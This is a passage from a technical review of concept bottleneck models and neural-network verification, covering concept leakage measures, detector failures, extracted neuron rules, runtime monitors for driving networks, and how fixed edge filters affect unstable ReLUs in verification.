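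A second experiment used artificial data in which three independent quantities are each positive or negative with equal probability, and the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the network concepts for only two of the three. If the two agree, they settle the label, and if they disagree, the label depends on the missing third. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases fall into this undecided group. A random "yes" and a random "no" are therefore both undecided a quarter of the time, and the head can then only guess which is which. The best possible AUC from true concept values is

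1 − ¼ · ½ = 0.875,

which is what a head trained on them achieved. With joint training the network reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried the third quantity as well. Each score alone predicted the third quantity's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

### Measuring leakage

Several measures compare a detector's score with the true concept value. Let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage for concept i as

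I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Ĉᵢ is the score, Cᵢ the true value and Y the label. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that graded scores add once the yes-or-no values are known. Estimating these quantities requires training further classifiers, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimates are.

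*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage more directly. It ranks the concepts by their correlation with the label, then trains one classifier on the true values of the least relevant concepts and another on their predicted scores. The second classifier should do no better than the first, so any advantage indicates leakage. The test repeats this comparison while adding concepts one at a time, and averages the differences in performance.

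*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a score for each kind of leakage, which is zero when the concept predictions contain no extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies these scores to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the head depends on the concepts.

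### Testing whether a detector computes its concept

A detector can also fail by measuring something other than its named concept, with or without leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined this with Elements, a set of artificial images in which the shape, colour and texture of every object are known. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes. They trained concept directions from several kinds of annotation, then compared two heads. One was trained on the resulting scores as usual. The other, the reference head, used the rule that correctly maps true concepts to classes, as a designer might write it.

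| Source of the concept annotations | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Reference head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, on images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True values, on different-looking images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True values, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (an image network matched to text) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

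Retraining the head hid every failure because the trained head learned whatever rule suited the scores it received, while the reference head depended on each score measuring the concept it was named after. With annotations from Grounding DINO, the trained head had perfect accuracy and the reference head barely beat the 3% expected from random guessing. The 85% concept accuracy is misleading because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely reports anything is usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO recognised the concepts poorly when they were present, probably because it had been trained on photographs and these images showed geometric shapes on a white background.

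Random mistakes in a quarter of the annotations did almost no harm. For the kinds of detector that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse, the pull of the annotation errors on training is proportional to the average of

(c̃(x) − c(x)) · a(x),

where c̃ is the annotation, c is the true value and a is the network's activations. Random errors are unrelated to the activations and average out. Systematic errors do not. If an annotator marks "boat" whenever there is water, the detector learns to respond to water.

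Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check that needs no concept annotations for the task. A designer trains a simple classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the task's images. The more easily it separates them, the less the detectors can be trusted on the task. On Elements, this measure of difference correlated above 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors. The artificial images in Elements make the effects unusually clear, and real photographs rarely come with the true concept values needed to repeat the experiment.

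### What it costs to stop leakage

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head does not solve the problem. It removes the graded differences between images, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about MNIST images than they expected. In their experiments, adding unnamed features to absorb the missing information did not keep it out of the named ones. Concept whitening, which removes correlations between features, also failed because uncorrelated features can still depend on each other.

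Independent training limits leakage at the head, which learns only from true concept values and so never learns to use small differences in scores. With all 112 attributes, Koh and colleagues' independent bird classifier was 4.1 points less accurate than the joint one. The loss of accuracy is much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts, and independent training reached 47.6%. A network with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%, so the difference could not be detected from concept accuracy.

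*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a term to the training loss to reduce leakage. The term penalises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that feature Zⱼ carries about the image X beyond the true concept Cⱼ. A second network predicts the feature from the concept's true value, and the loss is lower when the prediction is more accurate. A feature that varies among images with the same concept value is harder to predict, so the term discourages such variation. To the extent that this prevents leakage, an incomplete list of concepts again limits accuracy.

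Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should accept some leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes keeping the extra information separate from the named concepts and adding a loss term for the label error when the true concept values replace the predicted ones, so that the head has to use the concepts correctly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the 522-feature network with those in the independent one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent networks share. Without the added loss term, 2.0 were the same.

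Agreement on the five largest weights is good evidence that the leaky network uses its concepts sensibly, and it may be enough for someone who wants to correct the network's mistakes. It is less helpful to someone who wants a guarantee, because the 500 unnamed features can still change the decision and the agreement doesn't limit their combined effect.

### Sparse heads and part detectors

Two other techniques produce networks that resemble concept bottlenecks, although the designer does not define the features in either. The first keeps all the learned features and simplifies the head. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with a linear head trained under a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This reduced the number of features used for each class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30, and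 ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. On Places-10, a small set of scene photographs, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%. Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest head within 5% of the best validation accuracy, so a designer could lose less accuracy by choosing a denser head.

The sparse head makes the network's decisions easier to summarise. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights for each ImageNet class, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse head and 58.5% with the ordinary one. They also showed people pictures representing five features of an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the network would assign to it. People chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse head and 36% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33%. The sparse head leaves fewer features to interpret, but people still had to work out from pictures what each one responds to,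 and a feature may respond to several unrelated things.

The second technique adds a training loss that rewards a filter for responding to a single part of an object, such as a beak. Training still chooses the filter's weights, and the loss encourages the intended meaning without guaranteeing it. The rest of the network may not use these filters unless the design makes the decision depend on them. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues also trained a related network to predict the attributes and the species side by side. It was more accurate than the standard network, at 83.8%. Changing one of its attribute predictions does not change the predicted species, because the species head does not use those predictions.

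### Semantic features for handwritten digits

Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, tried to build a small network in which every layer has an understandable purpose. The designer specifies how a feature may vary, and training finds the feature itself. Such a "semantic feature" consists of a base pattern f and a set of permitted variations L(p), for example small shifts, rotations and stretches. Its response to an image d is the best match among them:

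max over p of ⟨d, L(p)(f)⟩ / ‖L(p)(f)‖.

The network distinguishes 3s from 5s in MNIST and has about 5,000 parameters. Its first layer pushes each pixel towards "off", "undecided" or "on", with learned thresholds at 0.365 and 0.556. The second checks whether each pixel lies on a bright line, using two small filters in 32 fixed rotations. The third matches eight base patterns, each in 32 variations, against the result. Four patterns are meant to support "3" and four "5". If their responses are a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, the trained network's score for "3" is

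1.07 · max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) − 0.78b₁ − 0.71b₂ − 0.80b₃ − 0.81b₄.

A digit counts as a 3 if it closely matches any of the first four patterns and none of the others. The learned patterns look like recognisable pieces of the two digits.

Accuracy was about 99.5% on ordinary images and 92% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which here changed each pixel by up to 0.3. The readable patterns contribute little to this resistance. Satkiewicz reports that the attacks easily fool the pattern layer when it works directly on the image. The thresholding layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%, and adding random noise to the training images accounted for about 62 points. Cutting the eight patterns to two lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

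A preliminary version for all ten digits, with about 20,000 parameters, reached 98% on ordinary images and 80% under attack. Its certified accuracy at that size of change is at most 80%, because an attack can reveal errors but cannot prove that no others exist. Satkiewicz cites about 94% certified accuracy for the best existing MNIST networks against changes of the same size. The design is easy to read but has no demonstrated advantage in provable robustness. Satkiewicz gives no accuracy for colour photographs, where the permitted variations would be much harder to specify.

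### Features computed from a written description

Describing a feature in words gives a designer the most freedom to define it, but the description may leave out details that the rest of the network needs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a substitute for one of its layers, with 32,768 features of which only 32 are active at a time, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, then used each description and the surrounding text to estimate how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these estimates to match each feature's usual distribution and fed them back into Pythia. Replacing all the features this way raised Pythia's prediction error by an amount statistically similar to setting the substitute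 layer's output to zero. The main problem was that the estimates activated too many features. They correctly rejected only about 80% of inactive features, and even a rate of 99% would have activated about 320 by mistake, ten times the number that should be active.

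## Which properties imposed features make it possible to state

Imposing features usually costs accuracy, and the main reason to accept the cost is the hope of proving things that nobody can write down over pixels. The argument has four premises:

1. Many intended properties concern things that no pixel formula captures, such as "the road bends right".
2. An imposed feature has a known definition, so a designer can write a property over it.
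3. A verifier can then check the head against that property.
4. The result holds for real images.

The argument relies on the common view that early layers extract features and dense layers contain the decision logic. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023) starts from this view. On this view, a requirement such as "steer right when the aircraft is left of the line" concerns the logic, and a verifier could check it without handling pixels.

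### From images to feature values

Let φ(x) be the features of an image x, g the head, P the set of feature values that meet the designer's condition, and ψ the requirement on the output. The designer wants to know that

for every image x with φ(x) in P, ψ(g(φ(x))) holds.

It is enough to prove that

for every v in P, ψ(g(v)) holds,

because φ(x) is always one of the vectors v. No image appears in this last statement, so a verifier needs only the head.

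Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) prove in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* that a network satisfies a property on a set of images B exactly when its head satisfies that property on φ(B), the set of feature vectors those images produce. This holds because the property's condition and the network's output both depend on an image x only through its feature vector φ(x).

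Verifying the head is therefore a legitimate way to verify the network. How useful this is depends on whether P matches what the designer meant and how closely φ(B) can be described.

### Properties over exactly defined features

The digit classifier's eight compass filters are defined exactly, so a designer can state properties in terms of their responses. For example, a 1 is mostly a vertical stroke, so a designer might require that the classifier never output 1 when all vertical-edge responses, in both directions, are at most 0.5. Two filters applied at 26 × 26 positions make this condition a set of 1,352 linear inequalities over the pixels, which a verifier can use directly.

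But a designer can write the same inequalities for a network whose filters are all learned. The verifier adds them to its description of the allowed images. This works for any feature φ with a known formula, because a condition on φ(x) is also a condition on x. Imposing such features therefore does not let a designer state more properties. It changes only where the verifier can start, since the head can be checked alone only if it receives those features.

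A classifier can also break the example rule by answering correctly. A faint 1 whose stroke differs from the background by 0.1 gives vertical-edge responses of at most 0.3, so answering 1 breaks the rule. Lowering the threshold would allow faint strokes, but a little noise would then exceed it, so the condition would apply to hardly any images.

The mismatch is much worse for "the road bends right". A bending road produces edges whose orientation changes with distance, but so do guard rails and shadows. Whether the edges belong to a road, and which way it turns, depends on how edge responses across the whole image relate to one another. A rule that correctly determined this from edge responses for every photograph would itself be a road detector, which designers normally have to train on examples.

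So the features that best satisfy the second premise are of little use for stating the properties in the first. Named concepts can express those properties, but only through a learned detector.

### A detector attached near the output

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, worked out this approach for a driving network developed by Audi. The network takes camera images and computes the next point the car should drive to and the car's orientation there. The researchers wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Linear inequalities describe the forbidden outputs, but they considered it practically impossible to describe images of roads bending to the right that way.

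They therefore trained a small second network, an "input property characteriser", on images that people had labelled as showing a right-hand bend or not. The characteriser takes as input the values of a layer close to the Audi network's output, rather than the image itself, and returns 1 if the road bends right.

Let n be the values of that shared layer, h the characteriser, and g the remaining layers of the driving network. The verifier searches for an n where h(n) = 1 and g(n) is a forbidden output. If no such n exists, no image can cause this combination, because every image produces some n. The search involves only the last few layers, although the whole network may contain millions of neurons.

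The proof covers a right-hand bend only if the characteriser detects it. Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that a characteriser with no errors on its training images makes none on any other image. They conclude that, if this assumption fails, the guarantee still holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it. This result requires the network to have also behaved safely on any training images of right-hand bends that the characteriser missed. False detections do not weaken the proof, because they only extend it to more images.

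That figure can be misleading for a rare property. Suppose one image in ten shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses one bend in twenty. Then γ is 0.5%, and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%. Among images of bends, however, the uncovered share is γ/(α + γ), or 5%. Both numbers must come from labelled test images, so this part of the guarantee is a statistical estimate.

Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network does not suggest steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and they suspect the network itself is the cause.

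For some properties they could not obtain a useful characteriser. One for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to output only a few numbers tends to discard unrelated information before its last layers. This is an argument for imposing concepts instead of searching for them afterwards. A designer who trains a detector for "vehicle in the next lane" and passes its score to the head can at least write the property in terms of that score.

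### Errors that the proof hides

A characteriser that shares layers with the network also shares the errors made in those layers. Suppose glare on a wet road makes a right-hand bend produce the same values in the shared layer as a left-hand one. The characteriser for right-hand bends returns 0, and the network steers left. The car is going the wrong way, but the property still holds because its condition is false for this image. Because the values are identical, no characteriser at that layer could tell the two bends apart.

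Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness, because the proof covers the step from concepts to decision but not the detector that scores the concepts. If the detector scores a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, a verified head will steer left.

A separate detector with its own weights is less likely to repeat the network's errors. Xie and colleagues train separate networks for the concepts, but Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that this requires more training and moves verification further from what the network itself has learned. The verifier also has to handle two complete networks, starting from the pixels, instead of a few shared layers.

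It is a strong assumption that detectors compute their named concepts. On the artificial Elements images, Schmalwasser and colleagues combined a correct rule with poorly trained detectors and obtained 4% accuracy. A proof about that rule would have been valid but of almost no use. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) traced concepts back to the image with interpretability methods and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Leakage further weakens the assumption.

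*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ties each concept to a particular region of a medical image, so that a person can check whether the detector used the right evidence. "Verifiable" here refers to this inspection, which can expose a detector that relies on the wrong part of a scan but proves nothing about scans that nobody has inspected.

### Feature vectors that no image produces

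Even with a perfect detector, one still has to describe φ(B). Verifiers usually use a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature and allows every combination of values within those limits. Many of these combinations may be impossible.

For example, two opposite compass filters at the same position, before any pooling, give the responses ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) for the same number u, so at most one of them is positive. Each response lies between 0 and 3. A box that bounds them separately allows both to be 3, with a sum of 6, although no image can produce a sum above 3. If the designer requires an output that depends on this sum to stay below 4, the verifier reports a violation that cannot occur.

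The exact definition of an imposed feature helps here because the designer knows how the two responses are related and can give the verifier the equations as extra constraints, which removes the false alarm. With learned features, the relations between values are usually unknown. Adding all such equations for imposed features, however, amounts to putting the filters back into the problem, so the designer has to choose between a small problem with false alarms and a larger one with fewer.

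Even with the filters restored, the inputs to be verified include images that no camera would take. Cheng and colleagues found that when they allowed every pixel to vary freely between 0 and 1, verification always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as too far from anything seen in practice. Mangal and colleagues say that describing realistic inputs exactly is an unsolved problem.

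Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the neuron values that their training images produced. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 over those images, the verifier checked only values in that range. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway and included variations in weather, lane and other conditions.

The recorded box was often still too large. Suppose the training images give two neighbouring neurons the values (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 1.0). The smallest box around these points also contains (0.9, 0.2), which is unlike any of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the example the difference is always 0.1, which rules out (0.9, 0.2).

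A set based on training images can also be too small, because a new image may produce values outside it. The method therefore includes a runtime monitor, a program that checks the shared layer's values while the car is driving and warns when they leave the recorded set. The proof applies to every image that does not trigger the monitor. The car needs some other safe behaviour when a warning occurs, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how often that would happen.

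The monitor cannot detect a mistaken characteriser. In the wet-road example, the layer's values are ordinary for a left-hand bend, so they lie inside the recorded set and the monitor gives no warning. The monitor checks the range of the values instead of assuming it, but their meaning is still assumed.

### Extracting features instead of imposing them

Gopinath and colleagues left the network unchanged and looked for features that it had already learned. Their method needs a small set of images labelled for the presence or absence of a feature. It records the neuron values that each image produces in a chosen layer, then trains a decision tree to predict the label from them. Each path through the tree gives a rule of the form

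if N₁ lies in [l₁, u₁] and N₂ lies in [l₂, u₂] and so on, the feature is present,

where the N's are neurons. The method keeps only rules with no exceptions among the images used to find them. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), a later extension, gives a simple example for handwritten digits: a feature is present if one neuron's value is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94.

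Such a rule can replace the feature in a requirement. "If the aircraft is left of the line, steer right" becomes "if these neurons lie in these ranges, steer right", which is a standard verification problem. The rule has the same role as Cheng and colleagues' characteriser but is much simpler and directly describes a box of neuron values.

Gopinath and colleagues first applied the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's distance from a runway's centre line and its angle to that line. With domain experts, they listed ten features: centre line, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, intersections and objects. They labelled 450 images by hand and used half to find the rules and half to test them. All the images showed cloudy daytime scenes with high visibility, so the rules could not cover other weather or night-time.

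The second network, YOLOv4-Tiny, detects objects in street scenes. Gopinath and colleagues used 2,000 images to find rules and another 2,000 to test them. The chosen layer has 798,720 neurons, yet the rules they describe have only 10 to 25 terms, with a precision of 69–74%. Their full results include rules with up to 29 terms and precision of up to 91%. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reprint these results in a replication study also titled *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*.

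In the table, precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that also have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule.

| Feature | Network | Terms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | TaxiNet | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | TaxiNet | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Position: left | TaxiNet | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Position: on the line | TaxiNet | 6 | 14% | 46% |
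| Vehicle present | YOLOv4-Tiny | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| Pedestrian present | YOLOv4-Tiny | 25 | 70% | 35% |

Recall matters most when the feature is the condition of a requirement. A proof that starts from the rule for "position: left" would cover about three-quarters of the test images with the aircraft on the left, and one that starts from "pedestrian present" would cover about a third of those with pedestrians. Low precision is less serious in this case, because it only makes the verifier check images the requirement does not concern. The designer can increase recall by combining several rules for the same feature. Precision matters more when the feature is the conclusion of a requirement, as in "the network reports a truck only if there are wheels".

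Gopinath and colleagues also proposed using the centre-line rules as a runtime monitor, since TaxiNet often fails when there is no line. Neither rule seems fully reliable for this. A monitor that rejects images satisfying the rule for "absent" would miss 88% of the test images without a line. One that accepts only images satisfying the rule for "present" would accept every test image with a line, but about 7% of the images it accepted would have none.

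### Replicating the extracted rules

Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments, because TaxiNet is proprietary and the retrained YOLOv4-Tiny was not available. They rewrote the method and applied it to MNIST digits and to microscope images of three kinds of lymphoma. Average precision was over 99% on both, while average recall was 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma.

Most of the features were the network's own output classes, which makes the high precision less encouraging. An MNIST network is trained to recognise "digit 0", whereas TaxiNet was not trained to recognise shadows. Formica and colleagues also tried features that group several digits, such as "line" for 1, 4 and 7, and "circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9. The rules for these two features had recalls of only 29% and 30% in the first network they tested, but 90% and 50% in another, LeNet-5.

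Retraining the same network on different parts of the data also changed recall, by up to 10 percentage points for digits and 23 for lymphoma. A designer who depends on extracted features would therefore have to find and test the rules again after every round of training. An imposed filter keeps its definition when the rest of the network changes.

### From extracted rules to proofs

Gopinath and colleagues described how to verify requirements with their rules but did not carry out such a proof. They also acknowledged that a network may not have learned an important feature, and proposed, as future work, building networks that represent high-level features and satisfy safety requirements by construction. That proposal is close to imposing features, but in follow-up papers on the tool Prophecy and on vision-language models, members of the group continued to analyse already trained networks.

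*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that extracts rules linking a layer's neuron values to the network's output, then tries to prove them with Marabou, a neural-network verifier. Such rules can split a long proof in two. To prove that a condition A on the input implies a condition B on the output, the verifier can prove that A implies a rule σ in the middle of the network and that σ implies B. It can reuse the second proof for other properties. In a network with imposed features, the designer could write σ in terms of those features instead of finding it.

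The tool was tested on an MNIST network with two convolutional and two dense layers. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 4,332 training images and 78% of the test images of that digit. For a rule about the digit 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits but timed out on the remaining three, after 20 minutes in total.

The rule for 5 nearly restates the answer. It applies to a layer of ten neurons at the end of the network, requiring neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and setting an upper limit for each of the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so if these neurons are the scores for the ten digits, the rule alone puts 5 ahead of eight of the other nine digits. Such a rule is easy to prove but describes little of what makes an image a 5.

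A report that the tool proved a rule also means little unless it states the region the proof covers. The tool first checks the rule for all images whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges of the supporting training images. If that fails, it fixes the layer's values to those of one image, and finally fixes the pixels as well. The last check always succeeds, because it covers a single image whose classification is already known.

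The tool can also use its rules at runtime to flag outputs that are probably wrong. In an experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images with text, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman looked for rules that predict when CLIP confuses cars and trucks. On test images, the rule for mistakes had 36% precision and 8% recall, so the approach does not yet work well on large models.

### Writing properties with words

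Mangal and colleagues defined a small formal language for stating properties of a network in terms of named concepts. Its basic statement compares how strongly two concepts are present. For example, a designer can require that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears".

They tested the language on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten kinds of object, using CLIP to give the words a meaning. For each concept, CLIP's text encoder turns several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", into vectors, and their average is the concept's direction q. A learned linear map turns the ResNet's 512 features w into an approximation of CLIP's features, z = Mw + d. The strength of the concept is the cosine of the angle between z and q,

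cos(z, q) = z · q / (‖z‖ ‖q‖).

When a property compares two concepts, the factor ‖z‖ is the same on both sides and cancels out. "Wheels is stronger than ears" becomes

z · q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖ > z · q_ears / ‖q_ears‖,

which is linear in w. The ResNet's head is also a single linear layer, so the verifier only has to solve linear programs. Each took less than a few seconds.

The difficulty was describing the realistic values of w. Mangal and colleagues first used a box around the features of all images the network classified as trucks, then a box around only the correctly classified ones, and then eleven smaller boxes for images with similar patterns of neuron values. The violations became smaller as the boxes shrank, but every property held only on boxes that had shrunk to a single point, which happened for two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes. Mangal and colleagues conclude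 that the properties hold only in small regions, much as local robustness does, and attribute many of the violations to unrealistic feature values inside the boxes.

The experiments by Mangal and colleagues also include a real case of shared errors. The ResNet classified a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly directly from the photograph, but when the ResNet's features were passed through the linear map, CLIP's classifier also gave the label "ship". Any concepts read from those features would have been unreliable in the same way.

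Dankworth and Schwalbe raise a different concern about CLIP, that its concepts may be too imprecise to separate similar shapes such as a circle and an octagon. They propose searching for violations of a rule, such as "a red octagonal sign must be a stop sign", instead of trying to prove it. They supply the missing concepts with small linear detectors for "red" and "octagonal", attached to the hidden layers where they work best. A standard attack then changes an image slightly until the detectors detect both concepts but the network no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

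This avoids impossible feature vectors, because every violation comes with an actual image. However, a violation does not show whether the detector or the classifier is wrong, and failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. The paper presents the method and some simple theorems but leaves the experiments to later work.

### Turning a sentence into a verification query

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) shows that some properties about the content of an image need neither imposed features nor a detector inside the proof. Its example is the requirement that a classifier still recognise a bird when something covers its beak. The beak occupies different pixels in different photographs, but in any one photograph it has a definite region.

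Their system works in three steps. A language model extracts the object ("beak") and the change ("cover") from the user's sentence. Grounding DINO, the object detector that did so badly on the Elements images, finds the object in the photograph and draws a rectangle around it. The system then writes an ordinary local robustness query,

for every image x′ that differs from x only inside the rectangle, and only by the stated change, f(x′) = f(x),

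and passes it to an existing verifier.

The language models identified objects and changes correctly in 85–100% of cases. Locating the object was much harder. On bird photographs, the best settings located it correctly in 55% of cases, and at least one of the four settings did so in 83%. On a table of credit applicants, whose inputs already have names such as "age", the system always found the right input. Designers hope that imposing features will bring images closer to this situation.

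A detection error matters less in Elboher and colleagues' method than in Cheng and colleagues', because the detector runs once, before the proof begins, and the user can inspect the rectangle and reject it. Cheng and colleagues' characteriser is part of the proof, so it must be correct on every image the property covers, including images nobody has seen.

This approach limits users to much narrower properties, because each query concerns changes to one photograph. A user can ask whether the network still recognises a particular bird without its beak, or a particular road sign with added noise. A user cannot express a requirement about every road that bends right, because no set of changes to a single photograph includes all such roads.

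## Whether imposed features make proofs easier to find

A property that is easy to state can still be slow to prove. Local robustness is easy to state for any image classifier, whether its features are chosen or learned, so we can use it to study proof difficulty separately. If a classifier with edge filters is faster to verify on local robustness queries than one with learned filters, the difference must come from how the two networks compute their outputs.

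### Where the solver's time goes

Case splitting is often the part of verification that takes the most computation, according to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022). A stable ReLU needs no split. The convolutions and dense layers between the ReLUs are linear and add much less work.

A convolution gives the verifier linear equations, whoever chose its weights. The first layer of the digit classifier produces 5,408 of them, one for each response. Replacing its learned filters with edge filters changes the values in these equations, but not how many equations, variables or ReLUs there are. Freezing the weights makes no difference either, because a verifier works on a finished network, in which all the weights are constants.

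Chosen features can therefore speed up a proof only by reducing the number of units, the number of unstable ReLUs or the network's Lipschitz constant. A designer may well use fewer filters than a trained network would have, but simple features tend to need a larger head. For example, the best dense head on scattering features for CIFAR-10 had about 33,000 ReLUs. The scattering transform also uses a modulus, √(a² + b²), which is curved, so a verifier that accepts only piecewise-linear functions cannot represent it exactly.

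A smaller Lipschitz constant helps because the range of possible values grows less from layer to layer, so fewer ranges include zero. But the range has to shrink relative to the response, so scaling down the weights is not enough. If a designer divides all the weights of an edge filter by six, its responses and their ranges become six times smaller, yet any range that included zero still does. The retrained head can then multiply the responses by six and restore the original sensitivity.

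### Edge filters on a flat patch

A short calculation shows that edge filters can make verification harder. Take a 3×3 filter whose weights wᵢ sum to 0 and whose absolute weights sum to 1, like those in PFNet18. Apply it to a flat mid-grey patch, where every pixel is 0.5, and let each pixel change by an amount δᵢ between −ε and ε. With no bias, the response is

z = Σ wᵢ(0.5 + δᵢ) = 0.5 · Σ wᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ = Σ wᵢδᵢ.

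The grey level cancels because the weights sum to 0. The remaining sum is largest when each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which gives ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε. Reversing the signs gives the minimum, −ε, so the response ranges over exactly [−ε, ε].

A ReLU placed directly after this filter is unstable for every ε above 0. A better bounding method cannot help, because permitted changes to the patch can reach both ends of the range. On a black background, as in MNIST, pixels can only become brighter, so the range narrows to [−ε/2, ε/2], which still includes zero.

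Images of digits are mostly background. If 400 of the 676 filter positions in an image are flat, the eight compass filters produce 3,200 unstable ReLUs at those positions alone.

Other filters are less likely to have this problem. If a filter's weights sum to S and its bias is b, its response to a flat patch of brightness c is b + S · c. Its ReLU is unstable only if this response is closer to zero than ε · Σ|wᵢ|. An edge filter with no bias gives zero on every flat patch, so its ReLU is always unstable there. An averaging filter gives 0.5 on the mid-grey patch, so its ReLU is stable there for any ε below 0.5. Training can give a learned filter a non-zero bias or weights that don't sum to zero, and either can keep its ReLU stable on flat patches.

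A negative bias solves the problem on flat patches. With bias b, the ReLU's input lies in [b − ε, b + ε], so if b is below −ε, the ReLU always outputs 0 and the verifier can drop it. For example, if ε = 0.05 and b = −0.06, the input lies between −0.11 and −0.01.

The negative bias also stops the filter from responding to faint edges. A vertical-edge filter with weights of ±1/6 gives a response of d/2 where brightness rises by d, so a bias of −0.06 hides any step smaller than 0.12. The bias makes ReLUs stable on flat patches, but a patch whose response without the bias is between 0.01 and 0.11 now has an unstable ReLU. On balance, the bias helps for images with many flat areas and few faint edges, such as scanned digits, but it may do more harm than good for photographs of grass or gravel.

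If the designer fixes both the filters and the biases, the number of unstable ReLUs in the first layer depends only on the image and ε. The designer can count them before training the head, but training the head cannot reduce their number. The best certified accuracies come from networks trained to be provable, and under dense-only retraining, such training could adjust only the head.

### Starting the proof at the head

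A verifier can avoid most of the convolutional layers by treating their outputs as free inputs to the rest of the network. Ostrovsky and colleagues built a tool, CNN-Abs, that does this for ordinary learned networks. It takes a local robustness query and works as follows:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every value in a late layer, usually the deepest max-pooling layer.
2. Disconnect that layer from everything before it, and let each value vary freely within its bounds.
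3. Verify the small network that remains. If the property holds there, it also holds for the full network.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run its image through the full network. If the image does not violate the property there, reconnect some of the values and repeat.

The last step deals with false alarms from combinations of feature values that no image produces. In the worst case, the tool ends up verifying the original network.

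Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on three MNIST networks with between 2,719 and 4,636 neurons, using pixel changes of up to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. They ran the same 900 queries with the verifier Marabou alone and with CNN-Abs in front of it. On queries that both setups settled, CNN-Abs reduced the average running time by 15.7%, and it settled 13% more queries within the one-hour limit. Nearly all the benefit came from properties that held. When a property was false, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before it found a real counterexample.

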